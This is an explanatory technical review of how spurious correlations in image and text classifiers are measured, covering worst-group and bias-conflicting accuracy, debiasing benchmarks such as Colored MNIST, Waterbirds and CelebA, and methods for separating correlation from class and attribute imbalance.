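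A more direct test is to change the background and see whether the prediction changes. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, did this with 12 image models fine-tuned on Waterbirds. They pasted each bird on a land and a water background and counted how often the two predictions agreed. Across the 12 models, the correlation between this consistency and worst-group accuracy, calculated from their published figures, is 0.94. Individual pairs of models can still differ a lot:

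| Model | Worst-group accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 89.3% | 93.9% |
| BiT-M-R50x3 | 80.5% | 92.9% |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | 75.1% | 88.9% |
| ViT-Ti/16 | 71.7% | 77.6% |
| BiT-S-R101x1 | 64.9% | 80.8% |

The first two models are nearly 9 points apart in worst-group accuracy but only 1 point apart in consistency. ViT-Ti/16 beats BiT-S-R101x1 by almost 7 points on the worst group, yet its predictions change more often with the background. Ghosal and colleagues counted agreement only where the model's original prediction was correct, so consistency is not exactly one minus the flip rate. It leaves out birds that the model misclassifies on the original background but would classify correctly on another.

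*HullProbe* (2026) reports an even closer relationship for ship classifiers. The ship's superstructure defined the label, but the researchers made the hull's colour match the label in 90% of training images. They applied five training methods, from ERM to last-layer retraining with group labels. Across 35 combinations of method and shortcut, worst-group accuracy had a correlation of −0.97 with the share of correctly classified images whose prediction flipped when the hull was recoloured.

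This agreement is partly arithmetic, because a correct prediction that flips when the hull changes colour becomes wrong, and if the recoloured ship is typical of its new group, such errors also lower that group's accuracy. The combinations also varied widely in reliance, with ERM's measured reliance ranging from 0.05 for a weak shortcut to 0.82 for a strong one. Correlations tend to be high when models differ that much.

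Such correlations support using worst-group accuracy to distinguish models that rely heavily on an attribute from models that barely use it. They give much less support for using it to rank two good corrections or to decide whether a particular model doesn't rely on the attribute at all. Worst-group accuracies of 90% and 91% allow flip rates of up to 20% and 18%, so the possible ranges overlap almost entirely.

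Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, report two corrections with similar worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds. Group DRO reached 91.0%, and a correction that overwrites the network's internal activations for the background reached 91.4%. But their measure of the background's remaining influence on the predicted probabilities was 0.64 for Group DRO and 0.27 for the other correction. The comparison favours the second method, because they trained it to reproduce the network's predictions for images without the original background.

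Overall accuracy can show just as little about how much a model relies on the spurious attribute. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026) tested language models on patient records that included a field linked to the patient's group. In one condition, the models' accuracies were within about 2 points of one another, but their reliance on that field varied by 16.7 points.

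## What does accuracy on bias-conflicting examples measure?

Worst-group accuracy treats each combination of label and spurious attribute as a separate group. Many papers on "debiasing", which is what part of the field calls these corrections, instead sort the test examples into two sets. Examples are *bias-aligned* if the spurious attribute appears with its usual label, as with a waterbird on water, and *bias-conflicting* otherwise. Aligned accuracy and conflicting accuracy are a model's accuracies on these two sets.

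Both metrics come from *Learning from Failure* by Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), who defined the sets using an imaginary classifier that relies only on the spurious attribute. The examples it would label correctly are aligned, and the rest are conflicting. This definition does not depend on frequency, so conflicting examples need not be rare. In CelebA, a classifier that labeled every woman blond and every man not blond would mislabel the rare blond men and also the non-blond women, who are the largest group.

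The correction that Nam and colleagues proposed, also called Learning from Failure, trains two networks at once. The first uses a loss that favours images it already finds easy, which pushes it towards the spurious attribute. The second network weights each training image by

$$W(x)=\frac{\ell_B(x)}{\ell_B(x)+\ell_D(x)},$$

where $\ell_B$ is the first network's loss on the image and $\ell_D$ is the second's. Images that the first network gets badly wrong therefore count most. These should mostly be conflicting images, because Nam and colleagues observed that networks fit the aligned ones first. The method needs no group labels for training.

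### Colored MNIST, Corrupted CIFAR-10 and BFFHQ

Nam and colleagues built their version of Colored MNIST from a standard collection of handwritten digits. They drew ten colours at random and assigned one to each digit. An aligned image shows a digit in a shade of its own colour, and a conflicting image shows it in a shade of one of the other nine. For Corrupted CIFAR-10, they took small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as planes, cats and ships, and gave each kind its own type of damage, such as artificial fog or coarse pixels.

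BFFHQ (Biased FFHQ) consists of real portraits, selected so that age and gender are correlated. The task is usually to tell young people from old ones. In *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (2024), young means 10 to 29 and old means 40 to 59. Nearly all the young people in the training set are women, and nearly all the old people are men. (*DeNetDM* (2024) describes gender as the label and age as the spurious attribute. Young men and old women are the conflicting examples either way.)

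*Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (2021) gives the following counts for the strongest correlation in common use:

| Dataset | Label | Spurious attribute | Aligned training images | Conflicting training images | Conflicting share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Digit | Colour | 54,751 | 249 | 0.45% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Object | Type of damage | 44,832 | 228 | 0.51% |
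| BFFHQ | Age | Gender | 19,104 | 96 | 0.50% |

Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10 also come in versions with about 1%, 2% and 5% conflicting images. In every version of Colored MNIST, the actual share is about a tenth lower than the nominal share. This would happen if the builders chose colours for the "conflicting" images at random from all ten, which would give about a tenth of them their digit's usual colour.

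Several datasets are called Corrupted CIFAR-10, so results from different papers are not always comparable. Nam and colleagues made two with different lists of corruptions, and in one of them the tenth option leaves the image unchanged. The 2021 paper uses a third list.

The test sets vary too. Nam and colleagues' "unbiased" test set has the same number of images for every combination of label and attribute, so a tenth of the Colored MNIST images are aligned. In *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts*, the unbiased test set is half aligned and half conflicting. For BFFHQ, many papers, including *SelecMix* (2022), test only on conflicting images.

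### From a hundred groups to two

Ten digits and ten colours make 100 groups, of which 10 are aligned and 90 conflicting. If all groups are equally large in the test set, aligned accuracy $A_{\text{al}}$ is the mean of 10 group accuracies and conflicting accuracy $A_{\text{con}}$ is the mean of the other 90. The overall accuracy is then

$$A=0.1\,A_{\text{al}}+0.9\,A_{\text{con}},$$

which is also the average-group accuracy. A model with 99% aligned and 60% conflicting accuracy scores 63.9% overall.

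A failure on one digit can be hard to see in these averages. Suppose a model classifies 95% of the conflicting images correctly for nine digits but only 50% for the digit 7. Its conflicting accuracy is still 90.5%. Even with a conflicting accuracy of 98.8%, a model could misclassify every image in one of the 90 groups, such as the green sevens.

An average over groups can hide much lower accuracy on one of them. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) lists a published result in which Group DRO had an average accuracy of 90.6% on a variant of Colored MNIST but a worst-group accuracy of 78.5%.

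Pooling the conflicting examples hides less when there are only two classes, but the pooled accuracy still depends on the group sizes. In the usual Waterbirds test set, waterbirds on land make up only 22% of the conflicting images, because landbirds are much more common. A model that correctly classifies 80% of the landbirds on water and 70% of the waterbirds on land has a conflicting accuracy of 77.8%.

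### When a model avoids the usual answer

*Learning Decomposable and Debiased Representations via Attribute-Centric Information Bottlenecks* (2024) tests only on the conflicting images in BFFHQ because half of the full test set is aligned, and a biased classifier can inflate its score by using gender to get that half right. This is a fair objection to overall accuracy, but without the aligned images, the test can't detect a model that uses the spurious attribute in reverse.

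Suppose that zeros are usually red. A model that relies on colour in the ordinary way is too ready to call a red digit a zero. A correction could instead produce a model that is too reluctant to do so. It would do well on red sevens and badly on red zeros, and its output would still depend on colour. The table compares three such models. (The last column is a score that combines the two accuracies.)

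| Model | Aligned | Conflicting | Overall, 10% aligned | Overall, 50% aligned | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the colour's usual digit | 99% | 60% | 63.9% | 79.5% | 74.7% |
| Ignores colour | 90% | 90% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Avoids the colour's usual digit | 60% | 95% | 91.5% | 77.5% | 73.5% |

The model that avoids the usual digit has the highest accuracy on bias-conflicting examples, and it also has higher overall accuracy than the colour-blind model on a test set with uniformly random colours. But if we changed each digit from its usual colour to a random other one, at least 35% of the model's predictions would change. On a test set where half the examples are aligned, it has the lowest accuracy of the models. Worst-group accuracy also reveals the problem, because the model's accuracy must be 60% or less on at least one aligned group.

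Corrections can produce such models because many of them give conflicting images extra weight. In training data with ten equally common digits and colours, colour carries no information about the digit when aligned images have exactly a tenth of the total weight. If 0.5% of the images conflict, each of them must count $9\times 0.995/0.005=1{,}791$ times as much as an aligned image for this to happen. Red remains evidence for a zero if they count for less than that, but if they count for more, a network can learn to treat red as evidence against a zero.

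The problem is worse with two classes. On BFFHQ, a classifier that labeled every woman old and every man young would score 100% on a test set of bias-conflicting images without using age at all. *DeNetDM* still treats higher accuracy on this test set as a sign of better debiasing. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022) makes the same assumption about BAR, a dataset of photographs of six actions, such as climbing and fishing, whose test images all show the action outside its typical place.

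### Published results

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, compared ERM with eight corrections. Like Nam and colleagues, they reported both overall and conflicting accuracy. Neither paper's main tables give aligned accuracy, so the aligned figures below are calculated from the other two and the make-up of the test set. For CelebA, the calculation assumes that conflicting accuracy is the unweighted mean of the accuracies on the two conflicting groups.

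| Dataset | Method | Aligned | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 0.5% conflicting | ERM | 100% | 28.2% |
| | Learning from Failure | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| | Group DRO | 83.1% | 57.1% |
| | REPAIR | 48.6% | 57.3% |
| CelebA, hair colour | ERM | 88.0% | 52.5% |
| | Learning from Failure | 87.2% | 81.2% |
| | Group DRO | 87.5% | 83.4% |
| Waterbirds, 2% conflicting | ERM | 90.3% | 47.5% |
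| | Learning from Failure | 56.5% | 75.7% |
| | SoftCon | 79.6% | 76.4% |

The Colored MNIST and CelebA results are from Nam and colleagues, and the Waterbirds results are from Lee and colleagues.

A drop in aligned accuracy is not a fault in itself. ERM classified the aligned digits almost perfectly because their colour indicated the label, and a model that ignored colour would lose that help. On Colored MNIST, Learning from Failure's accuracies on aligned and bias-conflicting digits are nearly equal, as we would expect if it used colour little, but both are low. The same kind of network reached 96.4% when Nam and colleagues trained it on data without the correlation, so the corrected network was still poor at recognising digits.

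Group DRO and REPAIR have about the same accuracy on conflicting digits, but they differ by more than 34 points on aligned ones. REPAIR, which reweights the training images so that the network's features carry less information about colour, did worse on digits in their usual colour than on digits in other colours. Nam and colleagues tested four variants of REPAIR and reported the best result, so its two published figures may come from different variants. Even so, the variant with 57.3% accuracy on conflicting digits can't have had more than 48.6% on aligned ones. REPAIR did worse on aligned digits in all four versions of Colored MNIST, so this is unlikely to be chance.

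Learning from Failure had a larger reversal on Waterbirds, with conflicting accuracy 19 points above aligned accuracy. Compared with ERM, its conflicting accuracy was 28 points higher, but its aligned accuracy was 34 points lower, and overall accuracy fell from 68.9% to 66.1%. If each kind of bird was equally common on both backgrounds, as in the usual test set, the 19-point gap means that the background still affected many predictions. Conflicting accuracy alone would have made this result look like a clear success. SoftCon, a correction that uses prior knowledge of the type of bias, had slightly higher conflicting accuracy and a gap of only 3 points.

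Lee and colleagues propose choosing models and settings by the harmonic mean of aligned and conflicting accuracy, which they call the Align-Conflict score:

$$\text{AC}=\frac{2\,A_{\text{al}}\,A_{\text{con}}}{A_{\text{al}}+A_{\text{con}}}.$$

A low value of either accuracy lowers this score. When Lee and colleagues selected models by this score on validation data instead of by average accuracy, the nine methods' mean conflicting accuracy on Waterbirds with 0.5% conflicting images rose from 33.3% to 52.1%, and overall accuracy rose from 60.8% to 66.4%. But the validation set in that experiment contained only six conflicting images. The score also doesn't guarantee a balanced model, since they used it to select the Learning from Failure model with the 19-point gap.

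Some newer papers report accuracy on both aligned and conflicting images. *DeNetDM* trains a deep and a shallow network branch together. On Colored MNIST with 10% conflicting images, the deep branch was right on 99.1% of aligned images and 1.8% of conflicting ones, so it almost never gave the right digit when the colour was misleading. The shallow branch was right on 96.5% and 93.1%. Seo, Park and colleagues (2026) note in *BiasEdit* that SelecMix, which trains on blends of images, had the best conflicting accuracy but a substantial drop on aligned images.

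### What a synthetic bias leaves out

Adding the spurious attribute artificially makes it easier to tell what causes a gap between aligned and conflicting accuracy. In Colored MNIST, a digit's colour has nothing to do with how clearly it was written, so a gap must come from colour or chance. In BFFHQ, as in CelebA, a gap could have other causes, since old women might look younger than old men.

But the synthetic datasets contain a single attribute that is very easy to learn. Nam and colleagues showed how much this matters by swapping the roles of colour and digit. With colour as the label and the digit as the misleading attribute, ERM scored 99.97% on the unbiased test set, even though 99% of the training images were aligned. With the digit as the label, it scored 50.3%. So a correlation in the data doesn't always harm a model, and these benchmarks use attributes for which it does.

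The correlations in these benchmarks are also extreme. Lee and colleagues added versions in which 20% of the training images conflict. ERM was still biased on these versions, with accuracy on conflicting images 7 points below accuracy on aligned images on Colored MNIST and 5 points below on BFFHQ. But it was now more accurate on conflicting images than Learning from Failure, at 92.0% against 90.0% on Colored MNIST and 92.9% against 81.4% on BFFHQ.

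Natural photographs may contain several spurious attributes that nobody has labelled. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases* examined this case by training classifiers on one collection of scene photographs, such as bedrooms and classrooms, and testing them on another. Learning from Failure scored 71.1%, compared with 79.3% for ERM, although it had beaten ERM by 11 points on BAR. One possible reason is that the method emphasizes any image that is hard for its first network. In Colored MNIST, such an image usually has a misleading colour, but a photograph of a bedroom can be hard for many other reasons.

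Corrections can also perform poorly on large pretrained models. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) applied a range of them to features from CLIP, a network trained on images and text. On UrbanCars, most gave lower worst-group accuracy than a plain linear classifier on the same features.

### Familiar and unfamiliar backgrounds

A test can break a correlation by reshuffling attributes from the training set or by introducing new ones, and the two can give very different results. Hidayat's bachelor's thesis, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2026), compared them by placing black digits on small photographs. In training, each digit had its own set of $N$ photographs, so a network could predict the digit by memorizing the backgrounds. One test set shuffled the same photographs among the digits, and the other used new photographs.

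With four backgrounds per digit, averaging the predictions of eight networks gave 42.1% accuracy on reshuffled backgrounds and 67.6% on new ones. In the reshuffled test, a familiar background steers the model towards a particular wrong digit. A model that relies heavily on familiar backgrounds can still do fairly well on new ones, because it hasn't learned to link them to any digit. New backgrounds can also cause errors just because they are unfamiliar. Hidayat therefore warns against comparing the two scores directly and bases conclusions about the shortcut on the reshuffled test.

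Hidayat also measured the background-follow rate, the share of reshuffled test images for which the model predicts the digit paired with the background in training. Unlike accuracy on bias-conflicting examples, this rate helps distinguish errors caused by the background from other errors. When a model misreads a seven on a background paired with zeros in training, the answer "zero" suggests that the background caused the error, while "one" suggests poor digit recognition.

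With eight backgrounds per digit, going from one network to eight raised accuracy from 71.3% to 88.4% and lowered the follow rate from 26.9% to 16.3%. The eight networks' accuracy and follow rate add up to more than 100%, so some test images must still have had a background that matched their digit. If the shuffling was random, about a tenth did. Even a perfect digit reader would then have a follow rate of about 10%, and using eight networks would have removed nearly two thirds of the excess over that. Hidayat notes that averaging might only cancel out the networks' separate uses of the background, without any one of them relying on it less.

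### Training without conflicting examples

Sometimes the training data contain no conflicting examples. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-1.7B to distinguish Spanish passages containing code from English prose. Either the language or the presence of code could separate the two classes. They then tested the classifier on the missing combinations, Spanish prose and English passages containing code, and it sorted these by language.

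The same answers from this classifier give low conflicting accuracy if code defines the label and high conflicting accuracy if language does. The two figures add up to 100% because code and language indicate opposite classes in every test passage. In a two-class task, conflicting accuracy therefore measures which feature determines the classifier's answer when the two disagree. A figure of 50% is ambiguous, since a classifier that put every passage in the same class would score 50% under either definition.

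The researchers repeated the test with 37 features of text, including hedging, emotional tone and lying. They gave each feature a strength score, chosen so that the difference between two scores predicts how much more a classifier relies on one feature than the other. They then left out one pair of features at a time and estimated the scores from the rest. These scores correctly predicted which feature the classifier would rely on more for 92.4% of the pairs. Language was one of the strongest features, while lying and sycophancy were among the weakest. AI agents did much of the work, and the researcher who wrote it up thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but gave the overall account about an 80% chance of being right.

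Which feature the classifier used also depended on how the researchers trained it. When the prompt told the model to distinguish code from prose, the fine-tuned classifier sorted by code versus prose instead of by language. The same kind of instruction barely affected a linear classifier trained on the model's internal activations. For a few pairs of features, the direction of the correlation also mattered. A model trained on confident, happy passages against hedged, sad ones learned to sort by mood, but one trained on confident, sad passages against hedged, happy ones learned to sort by confidence.

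## How can a spurious correlation be told apart from class and attribute imbalance?

A group can be rare in training because it contradicts a spurious correlation, because its label is rare, or because its attribute value is rare. Blond men are rare in CelebA partly because few people of either gender are blond. In any of these cases, a model may do badly on the group, and rebalancing the data may help. The improvement is evidence about a shortcut only if the label and the attribute were correlated in the training data.

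### Four kinds of shift

Yang and colleagues separate these causes with their three-factor formula for the probability of a label. With two labels, 1 and 0, taking the logarithm of the odds turns the product into a sum of a core term, an attribute term and a class term:

$$\log\frac{P(1\mid x)}{P(0\mid x)}=\underbrace{\log\frac{P(x_{core}\mid 1)}{P(x_{core}\mid 0)}}_{\text{core}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{P(a\mid 1,x_{core})}{P(a\mid 0,x_{core})}}_{\text{attribute}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{P(1)}{P(0)}}_{\text{class}}.$$

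An ideal classifier answers 1 when the sum is positive. Yang and colleagues assume that the core term is the same in training and in use, so errors come from the other two. They define four shifts between training and test data:

- **Spurious correlation:** in training, an attribute value is much more frequent with one label than the core feature alone would lead us to expect. In the test data it is not.
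- **Attribute imbalance:** some attribute values are much rarer than others in training but equally common in the test data.
- **Class imbalance:** the same, but for labels.
- **Attribute generalization:** some attribute values never occur in training, such as snow behind a bird.

They place attribute imbalance in the attribute term and expect it to lower the model's confidence on rare attribute values. But if a value is equally rare with every label, the two probabilities in the attribute term are equal and the term is zero. An ideal classifier would then ignore the attribute, so any harm from attribute imbalance alone must come from having too few examples to learn from. For instance, a network might see too few birds on water to learn what birds look like there.

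To measure the correlation, Yang and colleagues use the normalized mutual information (NMI) between the attribute $A$ and the label $Y$. For class imbalance they use the normalized entropy of the label:

$$\text{NMI}=\frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A)+H(Y)},\qquad H_{\text{norm}}(Y)=\frac{H(Y)}{\log k}.$$

Here $H(Y)=-\sum_y P(y)\log P(y)$ is the entropy, and $k$ is the number of labels. NMI is 0 when label and attribute are independent and 1 when each determines the other. Normalized entropy is 1 when all labels are equally common and approaches 0 as one label takes over. The same formula applied to $A$ measures attribute imbalance. The check for attribute generalization is simply whether the test set has groups that are missing from training.

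### Two datasets with equally small groups

The following two invented datasets have 1,000 images each.

| | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 810 | 490 |
| Landbirds on water | 90 | 10 |
| Waterbirds on land | 90 | 10 |
| Waterbirds on water | 10 | 490 |
| NMI | 0 | 0.86 |
| Normalized entropy of the label | 0.47 | 1 |
| Normalized entropy of the background | 0.47 | 1 |

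In the first dataset, 10% of the landbirds and 10% of the waterbirds are on water, so the background says nothing about the bird. Each group's share is the product of its label's share and its background's share, as in $0.01=0.1\times0.1$. Mutual information adds up the terms

$$P(a,y)\log_2\frac{P(a,y)}{P(a)P(y)},$$

and here every logarithm is $\log_2 1=0$.

In the second dataset, each large group contributes $0.49\log_2(0.49/0.25)\approx0.476$ bits and each small one $0.01\log_2(0.01/0.25)\approx-0.046$ bits, for a total of 0.86 bits. Both entropies are 1 bit, so the NMI is also 0.86. A model that used only the background would classify 98% of these images correctly.

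The smallest group has 10 images in both datasets, so we can't tell from its size whether a correlation exists. In the first dataset, bird and background even match in the smallest group.

However, a low NMI doesn't rule out a strong shortcut. Yang and colleagues include CXRMultisite, a set of chest X-rays from two hospital collections in which 90% of the pneumonia patients come from one collection and 90% of the healthy patients from the other. Its NMI is only 0.13 because pneumonia is so rare that there is little uncertainty about the label. If the two labels were equally common, the same 90% split would give an NMI of 0.53.

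Rare attributes have a similar effect. A word that occurred in 2% of texts, always with the same one of two equally common labels, would have an NMI of about 0.04. That is also the figure for MultiNLI, where negation words are rare. (NMI also ignores how easily a model can detect the attribute, as Yang and colleagues point out.)

This may be one reason papers classify the same datasets differently. Yang and colleagues list only attribute imbalance for MultiNLI, and both a spurious correlation and class imbalance for CelebA. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) instead calls MultiNLI an example of spurious correlations and CelebA an example of attribute imbalance. *Mind the GAP* (Rudner, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adopts Yang and colleagues' definitions but describes its benchmark datasets as combinations of all three. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious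 Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) mistakenly describes the classes in Waterbirds as nearly balanced, although landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.3 to 1.

### Similar gains from different causes

Yang and colleagues tested 20 training methods on 12 datasets of photographs, text, chest X-rays and clinical notes. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, then retrained with the best one under three random seeds. They did this with group labels for both training and validation, for validation only, and for neither. In total, they trained more than 10,000 models.

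They then sorted the datasets by their dominant shift. Existing methods used without group labels consistently improved worst-group accuracy under spurious correlation and class imbalance, but helped little under attribute imbalance and not at all under attribute generalization.

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues separately balanced the training of the network's internal features and of its final classifier. They balanced by group, or by class where they had no attribute labels. The table shows the percentage-point change in worst-group accuracy compared with ERM.

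| Dominant shift | Balancing the features | Balancing the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute generalization | −0.4 | −0.4 |

These results fit the formula. A final classifier can cancel a misleading class term by adding a constant to its scores, and a misleading attribute term by giving the background less weight. It can't make up for features that the network never learned, which would explain the zero under attribute imbalance. But balancing the features gained only 1.1 points, and each row averages over several datasets, many of which combine shifts.

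If rebalancing raises worst-group accuracy by ten points, then, the cause could be either a spurious correlation or class imbalance. Results for individual datasets make this clearer. Class resampling draws equally often from each class and uses no attribute labels:

| Dataset | NMI | Normalized entropy of the label | ERM, worst group | Class resampling, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | below 0.001 | 0.47 | 41.7% | 74.3% |
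| CelebA | 0.11 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 74.1% |
| Waterbirds | 0.67 | 0.78 | 69.1% | 70.0% |

The largest gain, 32.6 points, is on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays where the attribute is a combination of race and gender. The label is almost independent of this attribute, so ending reliance on a correlation between them can't explain such a large gain. The networks may still have used other shortcuts in the X-rays, which the NMI doesn't measure.

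Class resampling removes the class term but not the attribute term, because it doesn't change the attribute's frequencies within each class. To show how much this can help, the next table uses the group counts to give each term's push towards the *wrong* label for an ideal classifier, in natural logarithms, assuming that the attribute and the core feature are independent within each label.

| Group | Class term | Attribute term | Total |
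|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| Landbirds on water | −1.2 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

(The totals come from unrounded figures.) For blond men in CelebA, class resampling removes almost half of the total without changing gender's contribution. On Waterbirds, it removes less than a third of the total for waterbirds on land, and landbirds on water lose the advantage of belonging to the larger class. This helps explain why resampling worked so much better on CelebA, and why its success there is weak evidence that the networks stopped using gender.

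### Why discarding data helps the worst group

Subsampling, which balances the data by discarding examples, often works well even though more data should normally reduce errors. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) explains this geometrically for linear classifiers. When a straight boundary can separate the training classes, standard training approaches the *maximum-margin classifier*. Its boundary lies halfway between the two classes' convex hulls, the smallest convex regions that contain each class's points. The boundary's position therefore depends on the most extreme examples, and larger samples usually contain more extreme examples.

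Suppose one coordinate measures how much a bird looks like a waterbird. Each class follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the two centres are equally far from zero on opposite sides. The most extreme of 100 examples is on average about 2.5 standard deviations from the centre, and the most extreme of 10,000 is about 3.9. With 10,000 landbirds and 100 waterbirds, the landbirds reach about 1.4 further towards the other class, which moves the boundary about 0.7 towards the waterbirds. The classifier then misclassifies more waterbirds on every background. Discarding all but 100 landbirds brings the boundary back to around zero.

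Now suppose the classes are equal in size, a second coordinate represents the background, and most birds are on the matching background. The two large groups, landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, spread out further than the small ones. If the difference is large enough, these two groups alone determine the boundary. Because they differ in both bird and background, the boundary is tilted, and the classifier gives weight to the background. As the large groups grow, the classifier approaches the one that training without the minority groups would produce. The tilt disappears when the groups are equal in size.

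Class imbalance shifts the decision boundary, and group imbalance tilts it. Only the tilt means that the model relies on the background, but correcting either the shift or the tilt can raise worst-group accuracy.

The argument depends on the tails of the distribution. If examples are spread evenly over a bounded range, a small sample reaches almost as close to the edge as a large one, so discarding data doesn't help.

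Chaudhuri and colleagues checked the theory by retraining the last layer of ERM networks on group-balanced subsamples. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. Results were similar when they reduced the features to four dimensions, where the theory applies best. The main feature had visible tails in each group. They conclude only that the effect might contribute to the success of subsampling. Balancing the groups both equalizes the classes and removes the correlation, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from undoing a shift and how much from undoing a tilt.

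The theory also assumes that the groups have the same shape and differ only in their centres. But LaBonte and colleagues found that in fine-tuned networks, the features of minority groups varied more along their main direction than those of the majority group in the same class, even when the classes were balanced.

*Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (2022) gives another reason why discarding data may do little harm: the number of minority examples limits what any method can learn. It proves that, in the worst case, no algorithm can beat subsampling unless the training and test distributions overlap strongly or the algorithm exploits additional structure in the shift. Still, balancing may not be the best choice for a particular dataset, and *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) cites earlier studies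 in which it was not.

### Controls that change one cause at a time

A class-balanced baseline equalizes the labels but keeps the correlation between label and attribute. The opposite control removes the correlation but keeps the frequencies. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, do this by giving each training example the weight

$$u(y,a)=\frac{P(y)\,P(a)}{P(y,a)}.$$

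Each group then counts as much as it would if label and attribute were independent. In the first of the two invented datasets, every weight is 1, so nothing changes. In the second, images in the large groups get a weight of 0.51 and those in the small groups get a weight of 25, so each group counts as 250 images.

To compare the controls, suppose that a measurement of the bird follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. Among birds with the same label, the measurement is independent of the background. A classifier that makes the best use of this measurement and the background would have the following results.

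| Training data | First dataset, worst group | First dataset, flip rate | Second dataset, worst group | Second dataset, flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 46% | 0% | 17% | 83% |
| Classes balanced | 84% | 0% | 17% | 83% |
| Correlation removed, frequencies kept | 46% | 0% | 84% | 0% |
| Groups balanced | 84% | 0% | 84% | 0% |

Group balancing brings worst-group accuracy to 84% in both datasets. In the first, the model never relied on the attribute, and moving the decision threshold would have the same effect. Comparison with a class-balanced baseline distinguishes the two cases, because group balancing adds nothing to that baseline in the first dataset and 67 points in the second.

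With real networks, the result also depends on how researchers balance the classes. LaBonte and colleagues found that discarding data from the larger class improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA but reduced it on Waterbirds. Discarding this data keeps all the blond men in CelebA and raises their share of the training set from 0.9% to 2.9%, but it cuts the number of landbirds on water in Waterbirds from 184 to about 56.

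When the smaller class was sampled more often or given more weight, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments first improved but then collapsed during long training. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting on the minority group within the smaller class, and well-tuned early stopping seemed to prevent it. A correction can therefore appear to have removed a spurious correlation when it was only compared with a badly trained class-balanced baseline.

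Weights that remove the correlation can let a few unusual images strongly influence the model. On Waterbirds, for example, each of the 56 waterbirds on land would count almost 15 times. Makar and colleagues acknowledge that such weights lead to high variance, and they add a penalty that makes the network's features similar for both values of the attribute.

The weights also require the attribute to be discrete. For continuous attributes, *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) uses permutation weighting. This method trains a predictor to distinguish real label-attribute pairs from pairs without the correlation, and uses its output to weight the examples.

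Discarding data can remove the correlation too. *Bias Mimicking* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2022) subsamples the data so that the attribute has the same distribution in every class. If the same share of every class is male, gender carries no information about the class. The classes don't have to be equal in size. In CelebA, one could keep all the blond people, 5.7% of whom are men, along with all 71,629 non-blond women and 4,342 of the non-blond men. Hair colour and gender would then be independent, but non-blond people would still outnumber blond people by 3.1 to 1.

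Researchers can also build training sets that differ only in the correlation. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) uses two selections of 10,000 images from CheXpert. One has 2,500 images in each of four groups, and the other has 25, 4,975, 4,975 and 25. Both have 5,000 images for each label and each attribute value. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* does the same with simulated data. It draws each of the two attribute values with probability 1/2 and makes the label match the attribute with probability $p$. With $p=0.98$, the expected group shares are the same as in the second invented dataset.

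Even these designs don't isolate the correlation completely. The smallest groups in the CheXpert selections shrink from 2,500 images to 25, so a lower worst-group accuracy could also come from having too few examples in those groups. A third training set, with equally small groups but no correlation, would help measure that effect.

Class imbalance and a spurious correlation can interact. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports an experiment on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images, in which the hospital was the spurious attribute. One hospital supplied 90% of the images in the smaller class and 10% of those in the larger one. The researchers kept the smaller class at 100 images and varied the size of the larger one. Average-group accuracy was lowest when the classes were equal in size, because the limited data produced weak features and the classifier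 partly relied on the hospital. Accuracy rose with moderate imbalance and dropped again at 30 to 1. Discarding data to balance the classes can therefore increase reliance on the spurious attribute.

### Low accuracy without reliance

Worst-group accuracy can remain low after a correction has removed the spurious correlation. A third invented dataset combines the class imbalance of the first with the strong correlation of the second. It has 882 landbirds on land, 18 landbirds on water, 2 waterbirds on land and 98 waterbirds on water. With the same measurement of the bird as before, the best classifier for these frequencies would recognize only 2% of the waterbirds on land.

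Removing the correlation while keeping the class and background frequencies would raise worst-group accuracy to 46% and end all reliance on the background. The classifier would still miss more than half of the waterbirds, but equally often on land and on water. Balancing only the classes would give a worst-group accuracy of 17% and leave the effect of the background as strong as before.

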